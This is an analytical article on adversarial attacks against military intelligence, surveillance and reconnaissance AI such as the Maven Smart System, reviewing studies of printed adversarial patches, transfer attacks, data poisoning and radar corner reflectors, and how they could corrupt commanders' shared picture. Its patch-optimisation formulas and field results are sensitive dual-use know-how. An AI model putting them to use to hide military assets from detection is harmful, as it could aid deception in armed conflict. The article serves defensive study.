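# Adversarial attacks on intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance AI, and the loss of shared situational awareness

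## How sensor data becomes a shared picture for decision-makers

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the collection and processing of information about an opponent or an area to support decisions. The information comes from satellites, drones, radars, intercepted signals and written reports, and there is too much of it for analysts to look through. Armed forces and intelligence agencies therefore use machine learning for much of the initial review. This software learns from examples how to recognise a vehicle, a ship or an odd pattern of movement. Its findings go into a picture of events that commanders and political leaders act on.

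An adversarial attack deliberately changes a model's inputs or training data to cause an error the attacker wants. Such an attack on ISR software changes what one side believes about the other, and the attacker may never need to go near a headquarters or its computers. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that AI analysis of large bodies of data makes it possible to use data corruption as a military strategy. It names the United States, Russia, China and Israel as countries adopting AI to support military decisions.

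Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers who worked with an early version of the main American system noticed one algorithm performing worse as the weather changed, and that operators sometimes switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop. On a screen, an accidental failure can look the same as an attack, because the tank goes undetected either way. But an attacker chooses which object is missed, where and when, whereas bad weather degrades detection of whatever is in view.

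### Situational awareness

Situational awareness has three levels, according to a 1995 paper in *Human Factors* by Mica Endsley, an engineer who studied pilots. At level 1, a person perceives the elements of a situation, such as four missile launchers at the edge of a wood. At level 2, the person understands what they mean, in this case that the launchers belong to a battalion that has left its barracks. At level 3, the person projects what is likely to happen next and judges that the battalion could fire within the hour. Each level depends on the one below, so if the launchers are inflatable dummies, a commander can reason faultlessly about the battalion and its firing time and still be misled.

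Shared situational awareness is an accurate understanding of the situation, held in common by people who must act together. The term entered military planning at the end of the 1990s through the American literature on network-centric warfare, notably the 1999 book *Network Centric Warfare* by David Alberts, John Garstka and Frederick Stein. According to this literature, networks let units share more information; sharing improves the information and gives the units shared awareness; and shared awareness lets them coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders, so the whole force acts faster. This works only if the shared understanding is accurate. A network guarantees neither accuracy nor understanding, and it can spread false reports as quickly as true ones.

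Headquarters usually share information through the common operational picture, a display of forces, objects and events that several of them use at once. Officers looking at the same display can still draw different conclusions, or all draw the same wrong one.

### The Maven Smart System

The US military's main AI platform for combining sensor data and supporting targeting is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, founded by the Pentagon in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), distinguishes the programme from the platform. The programme, Maven, includes the models that recognise possible targets. The platform shows those models' results on a map alongside many other feeds, and people can use it to plan and order strikes. Palantir, a data-integration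 company, is the prime software integrator.

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025), an official notice to units, described Maven Smart System as a "single pane of glass" on top of a data management system. Maven's main purpose for the Marines was to maintain awareness of what is at sea, coordinate fires and track supplies. The licence then covered listed commands on the military's secret-level network. An October 2026 agreement opened the platform to every Marine command, including reserves, according to Terrill's *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

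Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported in March that every US combatant command, the top-level headquarters that run operations, uses the platform's digital map. Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. NATO bought its own version in March 2025 for purposes including intelligence fusion, targeting, battlespace awareness and planning, according to *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), from the alliance's communications agency, NCIA. *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, reports that by that August the software was running across Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that commands its forces,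 and staff were preparing to build it into the alliance's largest exercises.

It is less certain how far all this amounts to a single shared picture. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director in fresh push* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official did not directly answer whether all the commands could use the platform's latest technology. Anonymous sources cautioned that the department had disclosed little about progress beyond "fragmented deployments". Error rates are even harder to find. Probasco, whose team watched a development exercise in 2023, deliberately left out operational details because the military was using the system.

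### One image, from the camera to the order

Suppose that an opponent has parked a mobile missile launcher at the edge of a wood and that a commercial satellite passes overhead. The satellite's camera records a digital image with a time and a position attached. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) instead builds an image from many radar echoes, and works at night and through cloud. The opponent is best placed to interfere at this stage because he controls the ground in the picture. He can cover the launcher, paint it or set a dummy beside it without access to anyone's network.

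On some sensors, a small model sorts the data before transmission. It processes the full image but may send only one section, or nothing if it detects nothing unusual. An opponent can still influence the model by altering the scene, but the manufacturer and whoever updates the sensor's software have access to the model itself. The selected data then travels over a link to the ground. Shaza Arif, writing in December 2025 in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, lists communication links among the targets of adversarial attacks, along with sensors and the points where people store and label data.

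On the ground, a detection model draws boxes on the image, each with a label and usually a score for how strongly the pixels match it. In Maven, a yellow box marks a possible target, and analysts remain responsible for validating the label, according to CSIS. Commanders used to wait hours for new satellite images and now get them within minutes with detections already marked, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Probasco counted at least 21 companies involved in developing Maven, and her interviewees put the number as high as 70, with one contractor bringing firms in and dropping them as needs changed. Any company that supplies training images, labels or code gives an attacker a way to tamper with the model before it is used.

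Next, sensor fusion combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is present. For example, a radar image may show metal at the same spot as the box, and an intercepted radio call may have come from nearby. The system merges all three into a single record with an identity, a position and a time. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in its Maven deployment in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the figure has since risen significantly. An attacker needs to reach only some of these sources, so one who cannot interfere with the satellite can still send a radio message for somebody to intercept.

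A person or a program must then use the record and older documents to write down what it means, for example that a battalion has moved out of its barracks. Language models now do part of this work. Palantir's tools in Maven let users analyze documents they upload and put questions to an assistant. In one example that the company published in March 2026, a language-model agent worked on detections from an outside AI system, so one model's output became another's input. Language models may also help with work well above Endsley's first level. A former technical head of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles US imagery intelligence, told the journalist Katrina Manson that they can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent.

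Reports from a commander's own troops travel through the same software. The Marine Corps has designated ODIN, an application inside Maven, as its official platform for operational reporting, according to Seapower's *U.S. Marine Corps Announces Full Transition to ODIN Reporting System*. Anyone whose writing ends up among the documents can therefore supply input to this stage, including a Marine who files a report or someone who wrote a public web page that an analyst uploads.

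The launcher now becomes a symbol on the common operational picture, a map built from records and text and shown in different versions to different viewers. Probasco describes how Maven restricts data and adapts the screen to each user's role and clearance, which helped NATO members take part in a 2023 exercise. Another function automatically sends releasable products to partner networks. An attacker would get in at this stage through a user account. Under the U.S. Marine Corps notice of 2025, applicants for an account needed access to the secret-level network and then faced a manual review. A disloyal user or someone with a stolen login could still put a false symbol on the map, but this is an old computer security problem that has little to do with machine learning.

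At the last stage, people use the shared picture to issue orders. In public demonstrations of Maven, a user selects a detected target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and follows its effects through ISR feeds. In the version that Probasco studied, the strike request first went up the chain of command for approval. An opponent can affect this stage only through the earlier ones, while the commander's staff can act on it directly. But if the opponent's deception still works on the ISR feeds, it also corrupts the check on whether the strike succeeded.

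The path from camera to order has grown shorter by design. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, fought largely to bypass the intelligence side and deliver AI straight to operations. This leaves fewer specialists between the AI's output and the person who acts on it. CSIS says Maven speeds up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but its evidence is about output and staffing, and it gives no measure of accuracy.

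### How an attack on a model works

Researchers call an input that someone has altered to fool a model an adversarial example. Let $x$ be an image, written as a long list of pixel values, and let $f$ be the model, which turns an image into a label. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The double bars denote the size of the change, and $\varepsilon$ is the attacker's limit on it, often so low that a person comparing the images would notice no difference. Adding $\delta$ to $x$ changes the model's output from "launcher" to "trees".

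Such changes exist because a model learns whatever pixel patterns distinguish its training images, including many that a person would not use. An image also has millions of pixels, so tiny changes to each can add up to a large effect on the label. An attacker who has the model can find these changes by calculating which way to adjust each pixel to raise the model's error most, adjusting it slightly, and repeating the process. Random noise of the same size seldom has this effect, which is one reason to distinguish attacks from accidents.

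An opponent in the field usually cannot edit the image file, so he has to change the scene, which changes the limit on $\delta$. The alteration can be obvious to the eye, but it can cover only the surfaces he controls, and it has to work at whatever height, angle and light the sensor has. One such alteration is an adversarial patch, a computed pattern that makes a vision model miss or misclassify objects when placed in a scene. Researchers disagree about whether laboratory results hold under these conditions. RAND, the American research organisation, notes in its study of real-world attacks that Gilmer and colleagues in 2018 found many of the field's threat models unrealistic or contrived.

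All of these are evasion attacks, which target the input of a finished model and leave the model itself unchanged. Data poisoning corrupts the data from which a model learns. It can produce a backdoor, a learned fault that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular marking on a vehicle's roof. Evasion has to succeed in front of the sensor on the day, while a poisoner works months earlier and needs access to the training images or their labels. In The Forge, Arif adds extraction, in which an attacker sends a model repeated queries to obtain sensitive information. Extraction doesn't falsify anything by itself, but the information can help someone prepare an evasion attack.

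An attacker may have full knowledge of the target model (a white-box attack) or no access to it (a black-box attack). Armed forces do not publish their detectors, but this secrecy may not protect them. *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a journal article listed by the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports that attacks often carry over between models trained for the same task, whatever their design or training data. An opponent could therefore train their own detector, compute a pattern that defeats it, and hope that the pattern also defeats the other side's detector. The article adds that many methods that stop a specific attack fail to generalise to others.

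MIT Technology Review raised two possible errors in software that analyses satellite images: it might report things that are not there (false positives) or miss things that are (false negatives). An attacker can want either. A false positive produces a yellow box, which an analyst can open and check. With a false negative, no box appears, fusion has no detection to combine with the radio intercept, and nobody gets the task of checking. Even a careful review of the software's detections can catch only invented launchers, so finding a hidden one requires somebody to look at images in which the software found nothing.

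### Danks's argument

David Danks, a philosopher then at Carnegie Mellon University, described the consequence for situational awareness in an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He wrote it for a project at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's notice of the essay, *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems*, is dated February 26, 2020. His argument has four premises and a conclusion.

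1. Opponents will build adversarial attacks against military AI. They have the time, energy and ability, and forces like to send such systems into areas that the other side controls.
2. These attacks usually do not fool people. A person who works with the system can therefore notice that something is wrong and correct it.
3. ISR produces too much data for a person to take part at every step, so some of the analysis will run unmonitored.
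4. Decision-makers take part of their situational awareness from that analysis.
5. So an attack can corrupt their awareness without anyone noticing.

Danks gives nuclear warning as the extreme case, but he applies his conclusion to any military action that relies partly on unmonitored ISR software. He also considers making the software show its evidence as a possible solution. His doubts include that a model on the sensor may not keep the original image, and that nobody may have time to look at the evidence in a real crisis.

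Few would dispute the part of the first premise about motive, but only tests outside the laboratory can settle the part about ability. The conclusion does not depend on the second premise. If people turn out to be poor at noticing these errors, awareness is in more danger, and Danks's own remedy of keeping a person in the loop loses much of its value. The third premise was a forecast that people "almost certainly" could not process the world's sensor data, and Danks gave no figures for it.

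Military publications have repeated the argument, though repetition adds no evidence for its premises. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), a conference paper from the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited body in Germany, repeats his passage on how hard these attacks are to predict almost word for word. In The Forge, Arif likewise singles out ISR as a field where teaming people with AI may not work.

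Danks argues that attacks on machines differ from the deception and manipulation that information gathering has always faced, because they produce errors that are bizarre from a human point of view. Researchers had got an image classifier to label a turtle as a rifle, and he writes that no ordinary deception would ever lead an intelligence officer to make that mistake. Unlike older tricks, these attacks don't have to be good enough to fool an officer.

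The reply does establish a difference, but strangeness also helps the defender, because anyone who has the image open can easily spot an absurd label. A sensible attacker would aim for a plausible error, such as a launcher classified as a lorry. The absurdity is also visible only while the image stays attached to the label. On the map, the turtle misclassified as a rifle appears as the same symbol as a real rifle.

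## Printed patterns that hide objects from overhead cameras

An opponent could cover a missile launcher with a camouflage net, which would hide it from both analysts and software, or fix an adversarial patch to its roof. The patch is a printed sheet that may stop the detector from drawing a box around the launcher, but leaves it in plain view of anyone who opens the image. A patch makes sense where a net is impractical, as on an aircraft that has to take off at short notice, and where software decides which images people open.

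Researchers have tested most of these patches only by digitally adding them to photographs. A few teams have printed theirs and photographed them from above, with conflicting results. One reported large effects from 40 and 60 metres up, another found that the effect vanished above about 30 metres, and a third detected no effect in the range it set out to test.

### How a patch is computed

A detector such as YOLOv3, a much-studied model from 2018, gives each box it proposes an objectness score between 0 and 1, for how strongly the pixels suggest an object of any kind. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold, often 0.5, so an attacker succeeds if he pushes every score on his vehicle below it. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, adapted a method that others had used against ground-level cameras. In effect,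 they looked for the patch $P$ with the lowest value of

$$L(P)=\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_k\, o_k\big(x,t(P)\big)\Big]+\alpha\,\mathrm{NPS}(P)+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(P).$$

Here $x$ is a photograph of the place where the attacker wants to hide cars, $t$ is a random change to the patch's appearance, such as rotation, resizing, a change in brightness or added noise, and $o_k$ is the objectness score of box $k$ once the patch is in the picture. The formula uses the maximum score because a single high-scoring box is enough to reveal a car, even if all the others score low. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many photographs and random changes. Averaging favours patterns that work under varied conditions, since a pattern that works in one exact photograph tends to fail once the camera moves.

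NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that ink cannot reproduce:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(P)=\sum_{u,v}\min_{c\in C}\|p_{u,v}-c\| .$$

For each pixel $p_{u,v}$ of the patch, it measures the distance to the nearest colour $c$ in the set $C$ of printable colours. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels in each colour channel:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P)=\sum_{u,v}\sqrt{(p_{u,v}-p_{u+1,v})^2+(p_{u,v}-p_{u,v+1})^2} .$$

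Total variation is high for speckle and low for broad areas of even colour. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two penalties. The program starts from random colours and adjusts the pixels step by step to lower $L$, as in other evasion attacks.

The smoothness penalty helps the attacker even in digital tests. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (June 2026) varied the penalty's weight for strips laid around a car. Without the penalty, the patch lowered the objectness score by 33% on average. With a moderate weight, it lowered the score by 81%. A very heavy weight cut the reduction to 47%, because the pattern faded to an almost uniform colour.

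Printing is less of an obstacle than one might expect. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (September 2026), Shrestha, Mahima and Perera printed a chart of 216 colours and scanned the result. The printed colours were about 46% less vivid than the software had assumed. They then computed patches from both the assumed and the printed colours. The duller printed colours gave a stronger patch against three of six segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, and a weaker patch against two of four detectors.

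### What the attacker has to know

Du and colleagues assumed full knowledge of the detector, which an opponent would seldom have. In a 2022 RAND report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues measured how much that knowledge helps an attacker. They trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 pictures, each 32 pixels square and showing one of ten kinds of object. The classifier labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then simulated attackers with five levels of knowledge about it. An attacker without the model trained a stand-in and computed the attack on that.

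| What the attacker has | Classifier's accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model itself (white-box) | 8% |
| Its training data and its design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten equally common classes would be right 10% of the time, so the classifier did little better than chance even under the black-box attack. The team also blurred the stand-in's training pictures to imitate an opponent with a different camera, and accuracy under attack rose only to 20%. Keeping the classifier secret preserved 10 of the 65 percentage points of accuracy lost in the white-box attack.

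This test favoured the attacker, who could change every pixel of the image file and whose changes did not have to survive being printed and photographed. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the stand-in may have been very similar to the target because the pictures in CIFAR-10 are so uniform.

With overhead images, it is harder to predict which models a patch will fool. Shrestha and colleagues computed a patch with full access to two models and then tried it, in a simulated city, on nine others. DeepLabv3, a segmentation model that the attacker had no access to, missed 77% of the vehicles it had found in the clean images, compared with 17% when the roof carried an ordinary cargo marking of the same size. SegFormer-B2, which is closely related to one of the two models they attacked directly, missed only 2% of the vehicles it had found. The 77% figure overstates the patch's effect, because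 DeepLabv3 had found only about a quarter of the vehicles without it. Still, an opponent who tests a patch on his own model can't assume that it will work on another, even a similar one.

### Tests with printed patches

Zhang and colleagues tested their patches outdoors on a Jeep Wrangler. They attached one or more to the vehicle, laid others along its route, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet (122 metres) as it drove through high desert and dense foliage. They ran the video through three detectors of the same design, each trained on different images, and assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of all three.

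Patches added by computer cut detection rates to nearly zero. Printed patches did much less. They disturbed the detectors at low heights, but above about 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve the pattern and the effect stopped. Even the successes were partial. In the published example from 100 feet, the detectors reported two objects instead of one Jeep, which still gives an analyst a reason to look. None of the three detectors had a class for Jeeps, so one often labelled the Jeep a building even without an attack.

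Du and colleagues had better results from higher up. They filmed three cars from 40 metres above a street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park. Some cars carried a sheet of 1.19 by 0.84 metres on the roof. Others stood between three strips of paper on the ground, each 3.2 metres long. This layout lets a driver park inside the pattern without altering the car.

The team used two measures. With $o$ for a car's objectness score without the patch and $\tilde o$ for its score with the patch,

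$$\mathrm{AORR}=\operatorname{mean}\!\left(\frac{o-\tilde o}{o}\right),\qquad \mathrm{OSR}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}(\tilde o)}{\operatorname{mean}(o)} .$$

The average objectness reduction rate (AORR) requires the same photograph with and without the patch, so it suits tests on a computer. The objectness score ratio (OSR) compares two separate videos and suits outdoor tests. A stronger attack gives a higher AORR but a lower OSR.

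In the street, the roof sheets gave an OSR between 0.20 and 0.34, so scores fell by 66% to 80%. In the car park, the three cars' scores fell by 79%, 49% and 25%. A car that starts at 0.9 and loses 25% ends at about 0.67, which is above the usual threshold, so the detector still reports it. The strips did better than the roof sheet on the computer, with an AORR of 0.81 against 0.71 in the street scene, but worse outdoors. This is probably because, as Woo and Lee suggest, a roof sheet moves with the car, while small errors in placing the strips change how they line up with the car.

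The outdoor results in Woo and Lee's 2026 paper appear to be the same data that Du and colleagues published in 2021. All eleven OSR values match, as do the totals of 5,225 and 2,126 video frames, and the caption to the 2026 table of outdoor results cites the 2021 paper. Only the computer experiments in the 2026 paper are new, so the evidence for a strong outdoor effect still comes from one test with three cars.

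Du and colleagues also did not film the cars in that test under a plain or randomly coloured sheet as a control, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the computed pattern and how much from covering part of the roof. As a rough comparison, a random pattern on the roof lowered scores in their computer tests by 29% in the street and 51% in the car park. Outdoors, scores in the street fell by much more than that, but scores for two of the three cars in the car park fell by no more than they did with a random pattern in the computer tests.

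Woo and Lee's new figures raise the same doubt. They report mean average precision, which measures how well a detector finds objects and how accurately it places boxes around them. It was 56% without patches, 20% with a random pattern on the roof and 6% with a computed pattern there. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to the computed pattern, but the random roof pattern lowered precision by 36 points, compared with 50 for the computed one.

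Shrestha and colleagues included such controls in their simulation by comparing each patch with an ordinary marking of the same size. The four detectors failed on 3% to 7% of vehicles with the patches and 1% to 5% with the ordinary markings. For the physical test, they printed a patch at model scale, put it on two die-cast vehicles and photographed each with and without it, scaling the camera distance to imitate a flight. Of the 24 pairs of photographs, 21 matched the simulated heights of 19 to 63 metres, and the detector did not lose the vehicle in any of those 21.

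Zero successes in 21 attempts do not prove that the true rate is zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate $p$ at which 21 failures in a row would have a probability of just 5%:

$$(1-p)^{21}=0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p=1-0.05^{1/21}\approx 0.133 .$$

The simulation had predicted a success rate of 0.121 from nearly overhead, which is below the bound. At that rate, 21 straight failures would still occur about 7% of the time. The bound is optimistic because the 21 pairs came from only seven camera positions. If all the pairs from one position succeed or fail together, the test effectively has seven observations and the bound rises to $1-0.05^{1/7}\approx 0.35$. The team says the sample was too small to determine whether the patch works outside the simulator.

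### Why the results differ

Shrestha and colleagues tested a much weaker patch. They required it to use printable inks, avoid detail too fine for the camera and resemble a real cargo marking, whereas Du and colleagues accepted whatever pattern the program produced. These requirements left the program 1,386 values to adjust, compared with 196,608 for an unconstrained pattern. In a separate trial with a smaller patch, similar constraints cut the success rate against one segmentation model from 4.2% to 0.1%.

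Du and colleagues also computed each patch from photographs of the same street or car park where they later tested it. A patch that has to work in only one place can be far stronger, as Shrestha and colleagues showed by comparing patches computed for a single image with one computed for a whole fleet of vehicles. With no printing limits, the single-image patches removed 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch, and the fleet patch removed 6.5%. The single-image result is an upper limit, since the team tested each patch on the image it was computed for. But it suggests that an opponent hiding a launcher at a fixed site, who knows roughly how satellites view it, has a better chance than one who wants a single design for a moving column.

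The tests also used different detectors: Faster R-CNN for the Jeep, YOLOv3 for the cars, and RetinaNet for the die-cast models. Nobody has tried one printed patch on all three, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement comes from the detector.

### How many pixels the pattern fills

Height matters mainly because it reduces the number of pixels that the camera spends on the patch. Shrestha and colleagues express this as

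$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s},$$

where $R$ is the number of texels (the small squares that make up the pattern) across the patch, $g$ is the width of ground that one image pixel covers, and $s$ is the width of the patch. Their patch had 256 texels across 2 metres, and they designed it for a camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 centimetres:

$$\rho=\frac{256\times 0.056}{2}\approx 7.17 .$$

Each pixel therefore covers about seven texels in each direction, or about 51 in all, and the camera blends them into one colour. The patch's 65,536 texels shrink to an area about 36 pixels square, and any detail smaller than a pixel is lost.

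In the simulation, the patch succeeded against one segmentation model on 69% of vehicles viewed from nearly overhead at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but on only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Based on the camera's specifications, the patch spanned roughly 47 to 75 pixels in the lower range and 23 to 28 in the higher one. Success also fell with viewing angle, from 29% within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. An opponent using the patch cannot choose the angle from which someone else's aircraft views it.

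The sharpest commercial satellites record pixels about 30 centimetres wide, so a patch 2 metres wide would span fewer than seven pixels. To span 47, it would have to be about 14 metres wide, much wider than a launcher's roof. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an opponent would need patches at least as large as a football field at realistic distances, and conclude that the method suits only targets that seldom move. The two estimates rest on different assumptions, but both rule out a sheet on the roof of a single vehicle.

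The 100-foot limit in the Jeep test is specific to the camera used, which recorded video at 1,080-pixel resolution. A longer lens would have resolved the same pattern from higher up. Differences in cameras may partly explain why Du and colleagues still saw an effect at 60 metres. Sharper images therefore involve a trade-off for the defender, because they give an analyst more detail of the launcher but also give the detector more detail of the patch.

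### A vehicle hidden in 99 frames out of 100

Zhang and colleagues add an argument that does not depend on resolution. Suppose that a patch works 99% of the time. Video at 30 frames a second gives the detector many chances, and the average time between exposures is

$$\frac{1}{30\times(1-0.99)}\approx 3.3\ \text{seconds}.$$

They consider this often enough for good software to track the vehicle. According to a note in the report, the figure assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

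Consecutive frames, however, are a thirtieth of a second apart and show almost the same scene from almost the same place. Success in these experiments depended on height, angle, lighting and the vehicle itself, which all persist from one frame to the next. In the die-cast test, the detector's confidence barely dropped at six of the seven camera positions, and the seventh accounted for nearly all of the average drop.

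Suppose instead that the patch works or fails for $\tau$ seconds at a time. The vehicle is still exposed in 1% of frames, but the average time between exposures becomes $\tau/0.01$, which is 100 seconds when $\tau$ is one second and almost 17 minutes when $\tau$ is ten seconds. A drone that films the vehicle for only ten seconds would have a 95% chance of detecting it at least once if errors were independent between frames ($1-0.99^{300}$), but a 1% chance if the patch works or fails for the whole pass.

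Correlation also has a drawback for the attacker, because when the patch fails, it fails for a second or more. A tracker can do much more with 30 detections in a row than with one isolated box, which software may dismiss as a false alarm. Isolated boxes 3.3 seconds apart are also harder to link than the argument implies. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres in that time, which matters little in empty desert but a lot in traffic.

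The argument does not carry over to satellites that take still pictures, because a satellite may take only one picture on each pass, leaving no second frame in which to detect the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues treat video and stills as equivalent because a detector processes video one frame at a time, but video gives the detector more chances to find the vehicle. They also assume the 99% figure for the sake of argument, and no printed patch in these tests came near it from the air.

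### Models that take instructions in words

Newer systems can search an image for whatever a user describes in words. CLIPSeg is the only such model tested in these studies, none of which attacked a large foundation model trained on satellite images. Shrestha and colleagues asked CLIPSeg to find "a car" and "a parked car" in their simulated images. Their two patches made it miss between 42% and 56% of the vehicles it had previously found, a far higher share than the detectors missed. But the ordinary cargo marking alone made it miss 33% to 37%. Given the prompt "a vehicle seen from above", it located no vehicle accurately enough to count as found, even in clean images.

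The team fine-tuned the other models on overhead images, but not CLIPSeg. Most of these failures would therefore happen without an attack, to any lorry with a logo on its roof. An analyst who relied on such a model would struggle to tell an attack from an ordinary error.

### Camouflage against machines in war

A brightly coloured sheet on a roof may stop the detector, but it is visible to anyone who opens the image and could attract an analyst's attention. Wise and Plested (2022), in *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets*, tried to make patches that people would also overlook. Their program alternated between adjusting the patch to weaken detection and bringing its colours closer to those of the part of the aircraft it covered. The detector's average precision fell from nearly 100% to 6.7%. A standard patch reduced it to 7.3%, but its colours differed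 from the original about one and a half times as much.

The patches were still far from invisible, however. When the team pushed the colours much closer to the original, the detector's precision recovered to 68%, about the same as with a plain white patch. The test was also easy. The team used five ordinary photographs of aircraft, made a separate patch for each, and did not print the patches or use overhead images.

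The best-known case of possible camouflage against machines in war is much cruder than a printed pattern. Satellite pictures from 2023 showed car tyres on the wings and fuselages of Russian Tu-95 bombers at Engels air base. A NATO official told CNN that September that the tyres were probably meant to protect the aircraft from drones, and that their effect was unknown. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said more specifically that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. Some missiles steer by comparing camera images with a stored picture of the target, and tyres might spoil the match. Both officials' explanations come from outside the Russian military, not from the people who placed the tyres.

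There is just as little evidence of the tyres' effect. No published test compares how well software recognises these bombers with and without tyres. When Ukrainian drones attacked several bomber bases in June 2025, Ukrainian video showed tyres on some of the aircraft under attack. But people helped to steer those drones by camera, so the raid provides little evidence of how well software alone would have recognised the aircraft.

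Tyres are also not an adversarial patch in the strict sense, because nobody computed a pattern to defeat a particular model. They change the aircraft's outline and texture, which may confuse software that was not trained on images of tyre-covered aircraft. They could also help the software recognise the aircraft. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, one segmentation model missed much of the plain white body of a box truck, and a grey square on the roof improved its outline of the truck in 96% of cases.

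## False radar returns, altered signals and the combining of sensors

A printed patch fools the detector but not a person who looks at the image. An opponent can also deceive the sensor itself, for example by sending false echoes to a radar or a false position to a ship's satellite receiver. The error is then in the original data, so it misleads analysts as well as software.

Zhang and colleagues studied radar and intercepted speech as well as cameras. They argue that an opponent who can deceive both people and software with false echoes has no reason to fool only the software. This is convincing if the two methods cost about the same, but false echoes require a transmitter and precise knowledge of the radar's position, while a metal reflector is cheap and needs no power. The reflector may be enough when nobody looks at the image, because it then only has to fool the software.

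### How radar forms an image

A SAR sensor moves past a scene, sends pulses out to one side and records the echoes. An echo's delay $\tau$ gives the object's distance, $r=c\tau/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light. The radar can separate two objects if their distances differ by at least about $c/2B$, where $B$ is the bandwidth of each pulse. A bandwidth of 591 megahertz gives a minimum difference of about 25 centimetres.

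Distance alone cannot separate objects that are equally far away. The software therefore also uses the phase of each echo, which is the point the wave has reached in its cycle. For every point $p$ on the ground, it computes a brightness

$$I(p)=\Big|\sum_{n=1}^{N}s_n\,e^{\,4\pi i\,r_n(p)/\lambda}\Big| .$$

Here $s_n$ is the echo recorded at the sensor's $n$-th position, at the delay expected for $p$; $r_n(p)$ is the distance from that position to $p$; and $\lambda$ is the wavelength. The exponential undoes the phase change from the wave's trip to $p$ and back. If an object stands at $p$, the corrected echoes are in step and add up to a bright spot; otherwise they are out of step and mostly cancel.

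A corner reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A radar wave bounces off the plates and leaves in the direction it came from, so the echo is far stronger than the reflector's size would suggest. Engineers measure this strength as a radar cross section, the area that an object scattering evenly in all directions would need in order to return the same echo. For square plates of width $a$, seen from the best angle, it is

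$$\sigma=\frac{12\pi a^4}{\lambda^2}.$$

At 12 gigahertz, a corner reflector with plates one foot wide has a radar cross-section of about 520 square metres, close to the 500 that Zhang and colleagues report. Doubling the width makes the echo 16 times stronger. According to Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, each reflector works over about a quarter of the compass, so covering every direction takes four.

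A reflector stands at a real place, so its echoes have the right delay and phase wherever the radar is. A transmitter has to imitate both. It can do this by storing each incoming pulse and sending back a copy altered to match the radar's exact position at that moment. Zhang and colleagues think an opponent who managed this could add noise or false information anywhere in the image. They left how well it works to a separate study.

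### Reflectors against recognition software

Zhang and colleagues tested reflectors using MSTAR, a public set of radar images that US government researchers made in the 1990s, showing ten types of military vehicle. They used a version that places the vehicles in larger landscapes and trained a detector to find each vehicle and name its type. They then added the simulated echo of a one-foot reflector. Mean average precision, which here also depends on naming the right vehicle type, changed as follows.

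| Test images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflectors at the centre of vehicles | 32% |
| Reflectors at the centre of vehicles, after retraining | 56% |

Retraining almost cancelled the attack, so Zhang and colleagues consider reflectors a poor tactic. They add that a reflector draws attention to the place an opponent wants to hide. Analysts know that bright spots are probably man-made, and simple software can find them without machine learning. The defender can then send a camera.

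However, the retrained detector had learned to handle a reflector at the centre of a vehicle. An opponent could place it elsewhere, and the defender has to discover the tactic before retraining against it. The precision figures also don't show how many vehicles the detector missed, because mistaking a tank for a lorry lowers precision too. Zhang and colleagues expect that larger reflectors could obscure a whole scene, but the test did not include them.

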